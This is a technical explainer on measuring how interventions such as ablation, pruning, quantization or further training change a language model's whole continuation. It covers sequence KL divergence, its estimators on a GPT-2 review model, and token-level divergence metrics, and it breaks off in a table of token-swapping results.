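# Measuring the effect of an intervention on a language model's whole continuation

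## What an importance measure is, and what the next token leaves out

An importance measure quantifies how much one part of a language model affects what the model does. The part can be a single connection in the network, an intermediate signal the network computes, or a sentence of reasoning the model has written. Researchers change or remove the part, run the model again and compare the two results. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs, rely heavily on these experiments. So do researchers who study whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer.

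The usual comparison uses only the model's prediction of the next word or piece of a word. It takes little compute and is exact. But users read whole answers, and in an answer of several thousand words, an early change may disappear or grow.

### How a language model generates text

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that add up to one. A program then picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. This loop stops when the model produces a special end token or reaches a length limit. The text at the start of the loop (the prompt, plus anything already written) is the prefix, and everything the loop adds is the continuation.

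Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. Two settings adjust the draw. One is temperature, a number that divides all the logits before the softmax. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1, they have about 0.94 and 0.06 at temperature 0.5, and about 0.67 and 0.33 at temperature 2. Temperature 0 conventionally means greedy decoding.

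The other setting, top-p, cuts off improbable tokens. With four candidates at 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05 and a top-p of 0.8, the program keeps the first two, which together reach 0.85, rescales them to about 0.71 and 0.29, and discards the rest. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues proposed the method in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) because plain sampling produced poor text. They attributed this to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens, each very improbable, but together sampled often enough to spoil the text. Not every provider lets users choose these settings. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list the removal of temperature, top-p and the similar top-k from the message methods of its Python library in August.

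A rollout is one sampled continuation. Two rollouts from the same prefix usually differ, because a different token early on changes all the later predictions. A prefix therefore fixes a probability distribution over whole continuations. This matters most for models that write a chain of thought, which is reasoning written out before the answer and can run to tens of thousands of tokens. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues that judging a model by its single greedy chain of thought misjudges its ability, because sampled chains often contain correct solutions that the greedy one doesn't.

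### Interventions

An intervention is a deliberate change that a researcher makes to a model's weights, its activations or text already written, to see what depends on the part changed. Weights are the numbers learned in training, which stay the same for every input, and a researcher can intervene on them by setting one to zero. Activations are the numbers the network computes afresh for each input. For example, GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, predicts "John" as the last word of a sentence that begins "When Mary and John went to the store" and ends with Mary giving the apple to somebody. A researcher can replace the output of one attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in the text) with its average over many similar sentences, and see how much worse the prediction gets. An intervention on text might delete one sentence from a half-finished chain of thought and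 let the model continue from there.

Interpretability researchers use the word ablation for an intervention that disables a component. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write the importance of a component as the gap in performance between the model with the component ablated and the full model. The gap turns out to depend heavily on what goes in the component's place. Researchers have used zeros, averages and values from randomly chosen other inputs. Li and Janson instead searched for the constant that does the least harm, and on the Mary-and-John task the median component's gap then came to only 11% of the gap with zeros and 33% of the gap with averages. By their account the excess comes from "spoofing": the substitute value feeds misleading information to the rest of the network, on top of removing the real information. So there is no such thing as the importance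 of a component apart from a choice of replacement. (Deleting a sentence raises the same difficulty, because some other sentence will take its place.)

### KL divergence

Comparing two sets of probabilities requires a measure of distance between them, and the standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes x it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) ).

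Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with probability 0.1, and an intervention changes both probabilities to 0.5. The KL divergence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 ≈ 0.37 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. It is zero only if the two distributions are equal. It is not symmetric (swapping P and Q here gives 0.51), and it is infinite if an outcome has zero probability under Q but not under P, as can happen when top-p sampling removes a token.

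Small shifts produce very small divergences, because near zero the divergence grows with the square of the shift. If the intervention had lowered the probability of "yes" only from 0.90 to 0.89, the divergence would be about 0.0005 nats.

### A next-token measure at its best

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) show how much a next-token measure can do in favourable conditions. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. To read its weights directly, roughly as one reads a program, they rewrote the model as about 331 million "virtual weights". Each virtual weight gives the direct effect of one interpretable unit on another, such as the effect of the input token "IN" on the logit of the output token "E".

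All these effects pass through a shared channel only 256 numbers wide, so the virtual weights cannot all take independent values, and some are large only because of this constraint. Turner, Wu and Batson use the term "interference weights" for those that do nothing useful or do harm, and they needed a way to distinguish them from the useful weights.

They scored the weights in two ways. Effectiveness estimates the KL divergence between the model's next-token predictions with and without the weight, averaged over training text. Instead of removing each weight in turn, they used an approximation that holds for small changes, ½ · E[Var(a)], where a lists the weight's contributions to all the logits and the variance is taken under the model's own probabilities. (Variance is the right quantity because adding the same amount to every logit changes no probability.) For a weight w that feeds a single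 output token j, this reduces to

½ · w² · E[ s² · p(1 − p) ],

where s is the strength of the incoming signal and p the probability of token j. A large weight can therefore score next to nothing, if its target is never a plausible next token when the signal is on.

A weight's helpfulness is the average change in loss when the weight is removed. Loss here is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A weight is helpful if removing it raises the loss and harmful if removing it lowers the loss.

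Their main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which the model completes correctly with "E" after "IN". Yet the largest virtual weight from "IN" to an output token points to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training set. By the closed form for helpfulness, removing a weight changes the loss at each position by ln(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))), plus sw if the target is the next token. The first term is negative for a positive weight, and the second never applies to "utions", so this weight can only raise the loss. It raises it very little, because other paths through the network push "utions" down. Its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner, Wu and Batson sorted by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" dropped out of the top places and "E" rose to second, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often.

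They then removed weights, starting with the least effective. Removing 70% of them raised the loss on held-out text by about 0.01 nats, from 3.38, and removing 85% raised it by about 0.07. Effectiveness is still a limited measure, because it has no sign and helpful and harmful weights are mixed in its middle range. Pruning also did not produce the small, readable model the three had hoped for, since nearly half of a random sample of weights had positive average helpfulness.

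Still, few measurements in interpretability are this precise. The precision comes from using fixed text. Turner, Wu and Batson ran the model over about 537 million tokens of existing writing. Every token supplied an observation, and a single pass scored all 331 million weights.

### From one token to a thousand

Fixed text also causes the limitation. If removing a weight changes the predicted word at one position, the model still receives the original author's word before it predicts the next. In generation, the changed word would join the prefix and could change everything after it.

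A difference in nats per token does not translate into a difference that a reader would notice. Losses add up along a text, so the 0.01 nats become about 10 nats over a passage of 1,000 tokens, and the pruned model typically gives the passage a probability about 22,000 times smaller than the original model does. (KL divergences along a model's own text add up in a similar way to the divergence between whole texts.) Even so, a reader might be unable to tell the two models' writing apart. Conversely, a model can achieve most of the reduction in loss and still write badly. The blog post *Dmitry's Koan* argues that any interpretation of a network holds only at some stated scale of precision, for which loss on test data is a reasonable proxy. It notes that simple statistics on runs of three or four tokens account for most of the loss that a large Llama model has shed since its random starting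 state. A text generator built on such statistics would be worse than the first GPT.

Rounding errors offer a natural experiment on this point. Computers store numbers at limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the varying output of model servers to this effect. The order of addition depends on how many requests a server processes together, and so on what other users are doing. Every run in effect contains a tiny, unintended intervention on the activations.

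Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models with greedy decoding under twelve combinations of hardware and batch size. At one point where two runs diverged, the first assigned probabilities of 49.75% to "know" and 43.91% to "have", while the second assigned 46.64% to "know" and 46.65% to "have". The KL divergence between those two predictions is only about 0.002 nats, but greedy decoding picks a different word in each. When one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model was run in a common 16-bit number format, more than 90% of its answers to 500 mathematics problems diverged at some point between runs.

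Accuracy on those 500 problems barely changed overall, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point across the twelve set-ups, though some answers could have flipped from right to wrong and others from wrong to right without moving the average much. On AIME 2024, a much harder competition set, the standard deviation of the same model's accuracy was nine points, or about three of the set's 30 problems, and the length of its responses varied by about 9,000 tokens.

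*Vega-Fafnir* (Khan and Kumar R, 2026) checked individual answers in a smaller model, over at most 128 tokens and with no chain of thought. Running the model in ways that differ only in rounding changed the text for 60% to 69% of 150 prompts. Among 192 altered responses to multiple-choice questions in which both versions named an option, the option changed in two. So most changes of wording in short explanations seem harmless. Neither experiment establishes how often that holds for long reasoning, and nobody could have identified the harmless changes from the size of the disturbance at a single token.

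### Measuring the whole continuation

The alternative is to let the model continue writing after the intervention and measure the text it produces. Sequence KL is the KL divergence between the distributions of whole texts with and without the intervention, so it is affected by every systematic difference in wording. Task success is the share of rollouts that end in a correct answer, regardless of the steps that led there. The rate of a behaviour is the share of rollouts, or of sentences within them, in which the model does something specific, such as expressing doubt or going back on an earlier step.

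These measures can give quite different results for the same intervention. Suppose an intervention makes a model stop halfway through a problem, check its arithmetic by another method for 200 tokens, and then give the answer it would have given anyway. This is a digression, a stretch of text that departs from the original course and later returns to it without changing the outcome. Sequence KL may be large, task success does not change, and the rate of checking goes up. Which measure a researcher should use depends on what the intervention was for.

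All of them also take far more compute than a next-token score. A rollout takes one run of the model per token, often thousands in all, and for task success it yields only a single yes or no. Turner, Wu and Batson, by contrast, got an observation from every token of existing text. Sampling also adds noise, and a result at one temperature or top-p may not hold at another. To interpret any measure on whole continuations, one therefore has to know exactly what it counts, whether a digression raises the score, and how many rollouts it used and at which settings.

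## KL divergence over whole texts: a GPT-2 model trained to write positive reviews

Sequence KL, the most inclusive of the measures on whole continuations, is also a close relative of the next-token measure, since it breaks down into next-token divergences. Let p be the original model and q the changed one, both continuing the same prefix. Each gives a probability to every complete text y, up to and including the end token, and the sequence KL is

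KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) · ln( p(y) / q(y) ),

where the sum runs over all possible texts. Nobody can carry out this sum. With GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are roughly 10^235 different texts of 50 tokens. Researchers estimate the sum from rollouts instead.

### The chain rule

A model's probability for a text is the product of its next-token probabilities. The logarithm of p(y)/q(y) is therefore a sum with one term per token:

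ln( p(y) / q(y) ) = Σₜ ln( p(yₜ | cₜ) / q(yₜ | cₜ) ),

where yₜ is the token at position t and cₜ is all the text before it. Sequence KL is the average of this sum over texts that p writes. One can take that average in two stages, first over the token yₜ with the text before it held fixed, and then over the text before it. The first stage gives exactly the next-token KL at cₜ, so

KL(p‖q) = average over texts from p of Σₜ KL( p(· | cₜ) ‖ q(· | cₜ) ).

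The KL divergence over whole texts can be estimated by having the original model write many texts, adding up the next-token KL at every position in each text, and averaging the totals. This uses the same kind of next-token KL as a measure on fixed text, but the model writes the prefixes, and the divergences are added up instead of averaged over positions.

### A digression that returns to the same answer

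Take the 200-token arithmetic check again, and suppose that the original model makes this detour with probability 0.1 and the changed model with probability 0.6. Apart from that choice the two models make identical predictions after any given prefix, and they give the same answer with or without the detour. Every next-token KL is then zero except the one at the fork, which is

0.1 · ln(0.1/0.6) + 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.4) ≈ −0.18 + 0.73 = 0.55 nats.

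So the sequence KL is 0.55 nats, while the outcome KL, taken over final answers, is zero.

The length of the detour doesn't affect the score. It would also be 0.55 for a check of 20 tokens or 2,000 tokens, or for a choice between two synonyms with the same probabilities. Sequence KL is the average strength of the evidence, in nats, that a text from the original model gives about which of the two models wrote it, and a single word can give as much evidence as a long digression. If the changed model also worded its check differently, those differences would add to the score.

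### Whose text supplies the prefixes

The calculation involves two choices that are easy to confuse. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning* (2026), a study of training one model to imitate another, separates them. The model that writes the rollouts determines which prefixes come up, and the direction of the KL determines which model the next token comes from. For a sequence KL, the next token must come from the model that writes the rollouts. If q writes the texts and also comes first in every next-token KL, the total is KL(q‖p), which is also a proper sequence KL. At the fork it is 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.1) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.9) ≈ 0.75 nats instead of 0.55.

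If the texts are sampled from q but each term is KL(p‖q), the total is not a sequence KL in either direction. Suppose the intervention also changed the wording inside the detour, adding 0.2 nats there. The original model enters the detour in 10% of its texts, so the new wording adds 0.02 nats to KL(p‖q). But q enters it in 60% of its texts, so averaging over texts from q would raise that contribution to 0.12 nats.

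KL(p‖q) gives most weight to what the original model usually does, so it is the natural choice for finding out what an intervention has removed. KL(q‖p) is more sensitive to new behaviour. If the original model never took the detour, KL(p‖q) would be ln(1/0.4) ≈ 0.92 nats, but KL(q‖p) would be infinite.

On fixed text, the prefixes come from neither model. If the text never reaches the fork, the fork contributes nothing, however much the intervention changes the model's behaviour there. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* likewise warns that on tokens from any source other than the expected model, the function's result is still a non-negative divergence but no longer estimates either KL.

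Fixed text can still be the right choice if the question is about that text. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, examines how a base model would have to change to follow the course of a version trained by reinforcement learning, so it compares the two models' predictions along text that the trained version wrote. Partly to avoid undefined values under top-p, it replaces KL with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and never exceeds ln 2. The scores indicate where the two models disagree, but adding them up does not give a sequence KL.

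### Small differences that add up

Shifting a choice between two words from 50–50 to 55–45 produces a KL divergence of about 0.005 nats. Few researchers would call that an important effect on the next token. But if an intervention makes this change at every position of a 1,000-token text, the sequence KL is 5 nats, nine times that of the digression.

If the choices are all between pairs such as "so" and "therefore", the argument and the answer stay the same. But a single choice that contributes 0.55 nats could be between a correct method and a wrong one. Readers need the length of the text to interpret the total, and even then they can't tell which kind of difference produced it.

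### What a small and a large value imply

There is nevertheless a firm relation between sequence KL and outcomes. Take any rule that assigns an outcome a to each text, such as its final answer, and let P(a) and Q(a) be the probabilities of that outcome under the two models. For a text y with outcome a, p(y) equals P(a) times the probability of y among texts with that outcome, and the same holds for q. Taking logarithms and averaging over texts from p gives

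sequence KL = KL(P‖Q) + Σ P(a) · KL( p(· | a) ‖ q(· | a) ).

The first term is the outcome KL, which researchers can estimate by counting answers across rollouts. The second is the average divergence among texts that end in the same outcome. It cannot be negative, so outcome KL never exceeds sequence KL. This is an instance of the data-processing inequality, which says that sorting texts into categories can lose information about which model wrote them but cannot add any. In the digression example, the second term accounts for all 0.55 nats.

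Pinsker's inequality turns the divergence into a limit on probabilities. For any event E that depends only on the text,

|P(E) − Q(E)| ≤ √( KL / 2 ),

with KL in nats. For the digression the limit is √0.275 ≈ 0.52, and the actual change in the rate of detours is 0.5, so the bound can be close to exact. At 2 nats it reaches 1 and excludes nothing.

A small sequence KL thus gives an unusually broad guarantee. If it is 0.02 nats, no behaviour recognisable from the text has changed its rate by more than ten percentage points, including behaviours that nobody thought to look for, which no list of separate tests could establish. But the requirement is severe, because 0.02 nats spread over 1,000 tokens allows an average of only 0.00002 per token. In the rounding example from Yuan and colleagues, a single token used up a tenth of the 0.02 nats. The guarantee also holds only for the prompts and sampling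 settings that the researcher measured, and an average over prompts can hide exceptions. If one prompt in a hundred has a sequence KL of 2 nats and the others have none, the average is still 0.02.

A large sequence KL implies much less. It establishes that the two distributions differ somewhere. The difference may lie in the outcome, in a digression, in a thousand choices of synonym, or in a few rare texts that the changed model has made almost impossible. Only a separate measurement of outcomes can tell these apart. (Nor does any KL establish whether one particular text would have come out differently, a question that researchers approach by running both models on the same random draws.)

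### Three ways to estimate it

The practical difficulty is that estimates of this divergence are noisy. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, compared several estimators on a small example. Their original model was a version of GPT-2 trained on film reviews from IMDB. The intervention was further training towards positive reviews with direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of responses in which one is preferred. For each training prompt they sampled four responses, making six pairs, and a sentiment classifier picked the more positive response in each pair.

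They then took 512 reviews kept out of training, used the first two to eight tokens of each as a prompt, and sampled 4,000 continuations per prompt from the newly trained model. Since they sampled from the changed model, they were estimating KL(q‖p) in the notation used here.

The plain Monte Carlo estimator averages ln( q(y) / p(y) ) over the sampled texts. It is unbiased, meaning that it averages to the true value over many repetitions, but the value from a single text can be far off. In the digression example, a text with the detour gives ln(0.6/0.1) ≈ 1.79 and a text without it gives ln(0.4/0.9) ≈ −0.81. The average is the correct 0.75, but the standard deviation for one text is about 1.3. An estimate from few texts may even be negative, although the true KL never is.

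The second estimator comes from a blog post by the reinforcement-learning researcher John Schulman. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, uses a control variate, an added quantity whose average is known to be zero and which tends to be low when the main quantity is high. Let r = p(y)/q(y). Over texts from q, the average of r is Σ q(y) · p(y)/q(y) = 1, provided q can produce every text that p can. So r − 1 averages zero, and

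−ln r + α · (r − 1)

has the same average as the plain estimator for any fixed weight α. The weight that minimises the noise is hard to calculate. Schulman proposed α = 1, which has the convenient property that the result is never negative, because ln r ≤ r − 1. On the digression this works very well. The two possible values become 0.96 and 0.44, and the standard deviation falls from 1.3 to 0.25.

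Amini and colleagues' own estimator uses Rao–Blackwellization, a standard statistical technique that replaces part of a random quantity with its exact average given what is already known. The changed model writes a text as before, and the original model then processes the finished text in a single pass to get its predictions at every position. At each position, the new estimator uses both models' full predictions to calculate the exact next-token KL over all possible tokens, whereas the plain estimator uses only the log-ratio for the sampled token. By the chain rule, summing these KL values over positions and averaging over texts estimates the sequence KL. The estimate can't be negative because none of the values it sums are.

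In the digression example, every text now gives 0.75 at the fork, whichever branch it took, so the noise disappears. In real text some noise remains, because rollouts pass through different prefixes and the models differ more at some prefixes than at others.

### Results on the review model

Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, using a model they trained by the same recipe. Vieira and Cotterell co-wrote both papers. The table gives the mean estimate in nats and, after the ± sign, the standard deviation when each estimate uses one text per prompt.

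| Estimator | Amini and colleagues | Re and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.69 ± 3.32 |
| Control variate, weight 1 | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.47 ± 35.67 |
| Control variate, fitted weight | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.36 ± 11.44 |
| Rao–Blackwellized | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.69 ± 2.05 |

The two columns are on different scales, but they are consistent if the standard deviations on the left are for an average over all 512 prompts and those on the right are for a single prompt. Averaging 512 independent estimates divides the standard deviation by about 23, and 3.32/23 is about 0.14.

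The right-hand column is more useful for judging a single intervention on a single prompt. With one rollout, the plain estimate is 6.7 nats with a standard deviation of 3.3. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.1 nats would take about 1,100 rollouts with the plain estimator and about 420 with the Rao–Blackwellized one. That reduction is worthwhile, but estimating the KL divergence for one prompt would still take several hundred rollouts.

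### Why the control variate fails at weight 1

The control variate made the estimates much worse in both experiments, although it had worked well on the digression. This happened because of how r behaves when the divergence is large. For a typical text from the trained model, ln r is around −6.8, so r is about 0.001. But r must average 1, so nearly all of that average has to come from very rare texts on which r is enormous. Amini and colleagues identify these as negative reviews, which the model often wrote before training and hardly ever writes after it. The effect was strongest for neutral and negative prompts.

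If a batch of samples contains none of these texts, r − 1 is close to −1 for every sample, and the estimate is about one nat too low. If the batch contains one, the estimate is far too high. Amini and colleagues attribute the low mean of 6.28 to numerical instability in computing r. Missing the rare texts would also lower the mean, and could by itself explain a shortfall of up to one nat. The observed shortfalls were 0.48 nats in the first experiment and 0.22 in the second.

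Choosing the weight from data does not reliably fix the problem. The best weight is inversely proportional to the variance of r, so when that variance is huge, the weight is close to zero and the estimator reduces to the plain one, as happened in the first experiment. In the repetition, the fitted version was still more than three times as noisy as plain sampling.

These results are consistent with Schulman's own tests, which used pairs of normal distributions with divergences of 0.005 and 0.5. The control variate cut the standard deviation from 20 to 1.4 times the true value at 0.005, but only from 2 to 1.7 times at 0.5, so its advantage was already much smaller at a divergence far below 6.76.

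The failure also concerns the ratio for a whole text. Training software usually applies Schulman's formula to each token and adds up the results (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025, *A Comedy of Estimators*). The ratio for one token is normally much closer to 1. If the review continuations were 50 tokens long, the length Re and colleagues used to match the original setting, 6.76 nats averages only about 0.14 per token. The experiment used whole-text ratios, so it is no evidence against the token-by-token version.

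### A guarantee that does not hold

Amini and colleagues also stated as a theorem that the Rao–Blackwellized estimator never has a larger variance than the plain one. Re and colleagues disproved it with an example of two-letter texts. The changed model writes "ax" or "bx", each with probability ½. The original writes "ax" with probability ¼, "bx" with ¼ and "bz" with ½. The changed model gives each of its two texts exactly twice the probability that the original does, so the plain estimator always returns ln 2 ≈ 0.69 and has zero variance.

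The Rao–Blackwellized estimator starts with 0.14 nats for the first letter. If that letter was "a", the second adds nothing, because both models give "x" a probability of 1. If it was "b", the second adds ln 3 ≈ 1.10, because the original model gives "x" a probability of only 1/3. The estimate is therefore either 0.14 or 1.24, which averages to the correct value of 0.69 but varies between samples. In the plain estimator, a low first term comes with a high second term and the two cancel, but they can't cancel here because the first term has been replaced by its average.

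Re and colleagues compared the two estimators on eight set-ups with 512 prompts each. The Rao–Blackwellized estimator had the lower variance overall in every set-up. When prompts were compared individually, the plain estimator had the lower variance in 1.5% of the 4,096 cases. Most of these came from one pair of models, Tülu-3 before and after preference training, where the figure was 12.3%. Although the theorem is false, the advice to use the Rao–Blackwellized estimator still holds in almost all the cases tested.

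Re and colleagues also propose fixing this by mixing the two estimators with a weight fitted to the data. At the ideal weight, the mixture can never be noisier than plain sampling. On the review model, mixing lowered the standard deviation from 2.05 to 1.90. Among the prompts where the Rao–Blackwellized estimator had done worse than plain sampling, the median variance fell from 13% above that of plain sampling to 3% below it.

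The gain varied more than the first experiment would suggest. On the review model, the variance was about 38% of the plain estimator's for 50-token texts but 86% for texts of up to 256 tokens. This is discouraging for measuring long chains of thought, though the result comes from a single pair of small models. On successive versions of Google's Gemma-2, which differed only slightly, the variance was 6% to 11% of the plain estimator's, equivalent to 9 to 17 times as many rollouts. Within the set-ups, too, prompts with a smaller KL tended to show larger gains. Removing one small component from a model should also produce a small divergence, so the method may work best on the interventions that interpretability researchers care about. But Re and colleagues compared separately trained models and didn't test ablations.

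*Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) applies the same technique to entropy, a measure of how uncertain a model is about its upcoming text, and reports very low variance with only two to four rollouts.

### Measuring and training are different problems

Much of the recent work on these estimators concerns training, where a KL term keeps a model close to its starting point. Its conclusions don't carry over directly to measurement, because training uses the gradient, the direction in which to adjust the weights, and an estimator can have the right average and still give a wrong gradient. Shah and colleagues found that Schulman's formula gave a wrong gradient both when they subtracted it from the model's reward and when they added it to the training loss. Training collapsed in the first case but stayed stable in the second. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs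 Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports that, for a different type of language model, the only stable choice was another of Schulman's formulas, ½(ln r)². That formula is biased as an estimate of KL. In Schulman's test it was off by 25% at a true KL of 0.5, which would rule it out for measuring large effects.

Papers also disagree about how much computation the method needs, for a similar reason. Amini and colleagues say their estimator adds no computational overhead, because a model already has to compute scores for its whole vocabulary to pick a token. *Influence-Directed Distillation* (2026), by contrast, calls it "prohibitively expensive" to obtain a teacher model's full predictions at every prefix. *KL for a KL* (2026) notes more narrowly that training on the exact divergence means passing gradients through some 150,000 vocabulary entries at each position, and that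 summing over only the most probable tokens takes less computation. Measuring an intervention requires no gradients, so most of the computation goes into generating the rollouts and running the other model once over each finished text. Access is a stricter limit, since the method can't be used with a commercial service that returns text without probabilities.

Reusing texts sampled from q to estimate KL(p‖q) rarely saves compute. In principle, one can correct for the sampling by weighting each text by p(y)/q(y). But these are the same ratios that spoiled the control variate, and Shah and colleagues warn that they have high variance on long texts. By a formula from Re and colleagues, even if the weights were the only source of noise, the variance for one text, relative to the square of the true value, would be Σ p(y)²/q(y) − 1, which is at least e^KL − 1. At 5 nats this lower bound is about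 147, so an estimate accurate to within 10% would take at least 14,700 texts. Sampling new texts from p takes much less compute.

### What 6.76 nats says about the reviews

The figure of 6.76 nats is well established, but on its own it is almost no help in judging whether the reviews became positive. Pinsker's limit is useless at that size. Splitting the KL into outcome and wording is more informative. Suppose the original model wrote a positive review half the time from a given prompt. Even if training made every review positive, the outcome KL would be only ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. Sampling from the original model and discarding the negative reviews would give a sequence KL of exactly ln 2. Under this assumption, about nine tenths of the 6.76 nats comes from changes other than whether a review is positive, such as changes in vocabulary, phrasing or how strongly it praises the film.

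## Token differences that change the outcome and those that only change the wording

The review model's total of 6.76 nats doesn't show which words the training changed. Other researchers have compared two models token by token on the same texts to find where they differ and which differences affect the result. An early attempt came from model compression, where engineers want a smaller model that still writes what the original would have written.

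### Where a compressed model first departs from the original

Engineers compress a model by pruning it (setting some weights to zero) or quantizing it (storing the weights at lower precision). They have often judged the result by perplexity, e raised to the average loss per token on existing text. Deiseroth, Meuer and colleagues (2023) argued in *Divergent Token Metrics* that perplexity can miss large changes in what a model generates, and proposed counting tokens instead.

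In this method, the original model first continues a prompt by greedy decoding. The compressed model then processes that text in a single pass, and a program checks at each position whether the compressed model's most probable token matches the one in the text. The first divergent token metric is the number of tokens before the first mismatch, so higher is better. The share of divergent tokens, despite its name, is the number of mismatches in the whole text. If the only mismatches are at the 31st and 70th tokens, the first metric is 30 and the second is 2.

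Only the 30 applies to what the compressed model would write on its own, because its text would be identical to the original model's up to that point. After that, the compressed model is still given the original model's tokens, so the 2 is the number of corrections it would need to reproduce the original model's text.

Deiseroth and colleagues proved that two models can have almost the same perplexity and still disagree on the most likely token at every position. In their construction, the top two candidates are always almost equally likely, so a tiny shift in the logits swaps them. The compressed model's total loss on the original model's greedy text does limit the number of disagreements. Wherever the compressed model disagrees, it gives the original's token a probability of at most ½, which adds at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats to the loss. The number of disagreements therefore can't exceed the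 total loss divided by 0.69.

They then used the first-divergence score to decide how heavily to compress each part of a model. They pruned 75% of the weights of Llama-2-13B in eight rounds, with further training in each. A quarter of the attention components lost more than 90% of their weights. Perplexity rose from 4.9 to 8.1, whereas pruning every part equally raised it to 13.5. Even so, the better of the two pruned models diverged from the original model's text after 5.5 tokens on average.

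In a quantization experiment, researchers rounded 150 of Llama-2-7B's components, about 80% of the total, to 8-bit integers. The quantized model's output matched the original's for an average of 71.7 tokens when they chose the components by first divergence, and 46.3 when they chose by perplexity. Yet the two versions had similar perplexities (5.489 and 5.500) and average benchmark scores (50.75 and 50.72).

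### A synonym counts as much as a wrong turn

Deiseroth and colleagues concluded that benchmarks fail to reflect the real degradation, but most of the extra divergences may have been harmless. When they converted the whole model with a standard 8-bit method, the first divergence came after only 36.1 tokens, yet the benchmark score was 50.81, slightly above the uncompressed model's 50.79. This result doesn't show which explanation is right, because benchmarks that need only short answers would miss errors that build up over a long text.

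Token metrics can't show whether a difference changes the outcome or only the wording. Suppose one compressed model writes "let us" instead of "let's" at the fifth token and then solves the problem exactly as the original did. Another copies the original for 80 tokens and then writes a wrong digit. Their first-divergence scores are 4 and 80, so the model with the wrong answer scores much better. Counting disagreements gives each model a 1. The first word of a digression also lowers the first-divergence score, whether or not the text later returns to the original conclusion. Divergence can also occur without compression. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) measured first mismatches between different serving programs running the same model.

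Researchers still count disagreements. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports 124 among 6,531 tokens for a version of Qwen3-8B compressed to 5.7 bits per weight. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) compared the disagreement rate with other next-token measures across 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. The rate was nearly equal to the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities), with a median ratio of 1.05.

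KL divergence was a less reliable guide to the number of disagreements than total variation. For one model on one set of texts, disagreements grew roughly with the square root of the average KL, but the conversion factor varied fourfold across models and texts, mainly because a few tokens with very large divergences can dominate an average KL. Felicio compared pairs of results from different models and texts. The result with the lower KL had more disagreements in 11% of pairs, while the result with the lower total variation had more disagreements in 1%.

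Total variation is therefore a good predictor of how many tokens will change, but not of how the changes will affect accuracy. Felicio also compared two ways of pruning Gemma-3-4B on grade-school mathematics problems. Both had a KL of 0.10 nats and nearly the same rate of disagreement, but one version lost 33.3 percentage points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8.

*R2R* (Fu, Ge and colleagues, 2025) separates the two kinds of difference by continuing the text after each one. In 7.6 million tokens written by a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, a 1.5-billion-parameter model would have chosen a different token at 10.8% of positions. At each of these positions, the large model continued from the small model's token to the end of the sentence, and a third model judged whether the new sentence still followed the same line of reasoning. The third model accepted "let us think" in place of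 "let's think", but rejected a case in which the large model had called a square hard to compute and rewritten it, while the small model's token led straight to a number.

Of all tokens, 4.9% failed this test, so more than half of the disagreements changed only the wording. The rate was 2.8% in mathematics and 9.7% in question answering. As a check, Fu and colleagues kept the small model's token wherever the difference was harmless and used the large model's elsewhere. This combination solved 16 of the 17 AIME 2024 problems that the large model had solved alone. But the judge compared single sentences, so it would also reject a token that started a digression that led back to the same answer.

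### Swapping tokens between a base model and its trained version

*Sparse but Critical* uses final answers instead of a judge. It mainly studies the base model Qwen2.5-32B and two versions trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems with checkable answers. The two training methods are SimpleRL and DAPO, and SimpleRL keeps the model closer to its starting point. On the trained models' own AIME 2024 responses, the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the base model was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO.

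To test whether the remaining positions account for the gain in accuracy, the team used cross-sampling. One model generated the text, but wherever the two models' next-token predictions diverged by more than a threshold, the other model sampled that token. The first model then continued from the new token. The team capped the number of swaps, after which the first model finished alone, and sampled 32 responses per problem.

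The table gives the average number of swaps per response that brought accuracy to about the other model's level or past it. It leaves out swaps where both models drew the same token.

| Test and training method | Model writing the text | Tokens swapped | Share of tokens | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | Base | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | Trained | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
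| AIME 2024, DAPO | Base | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
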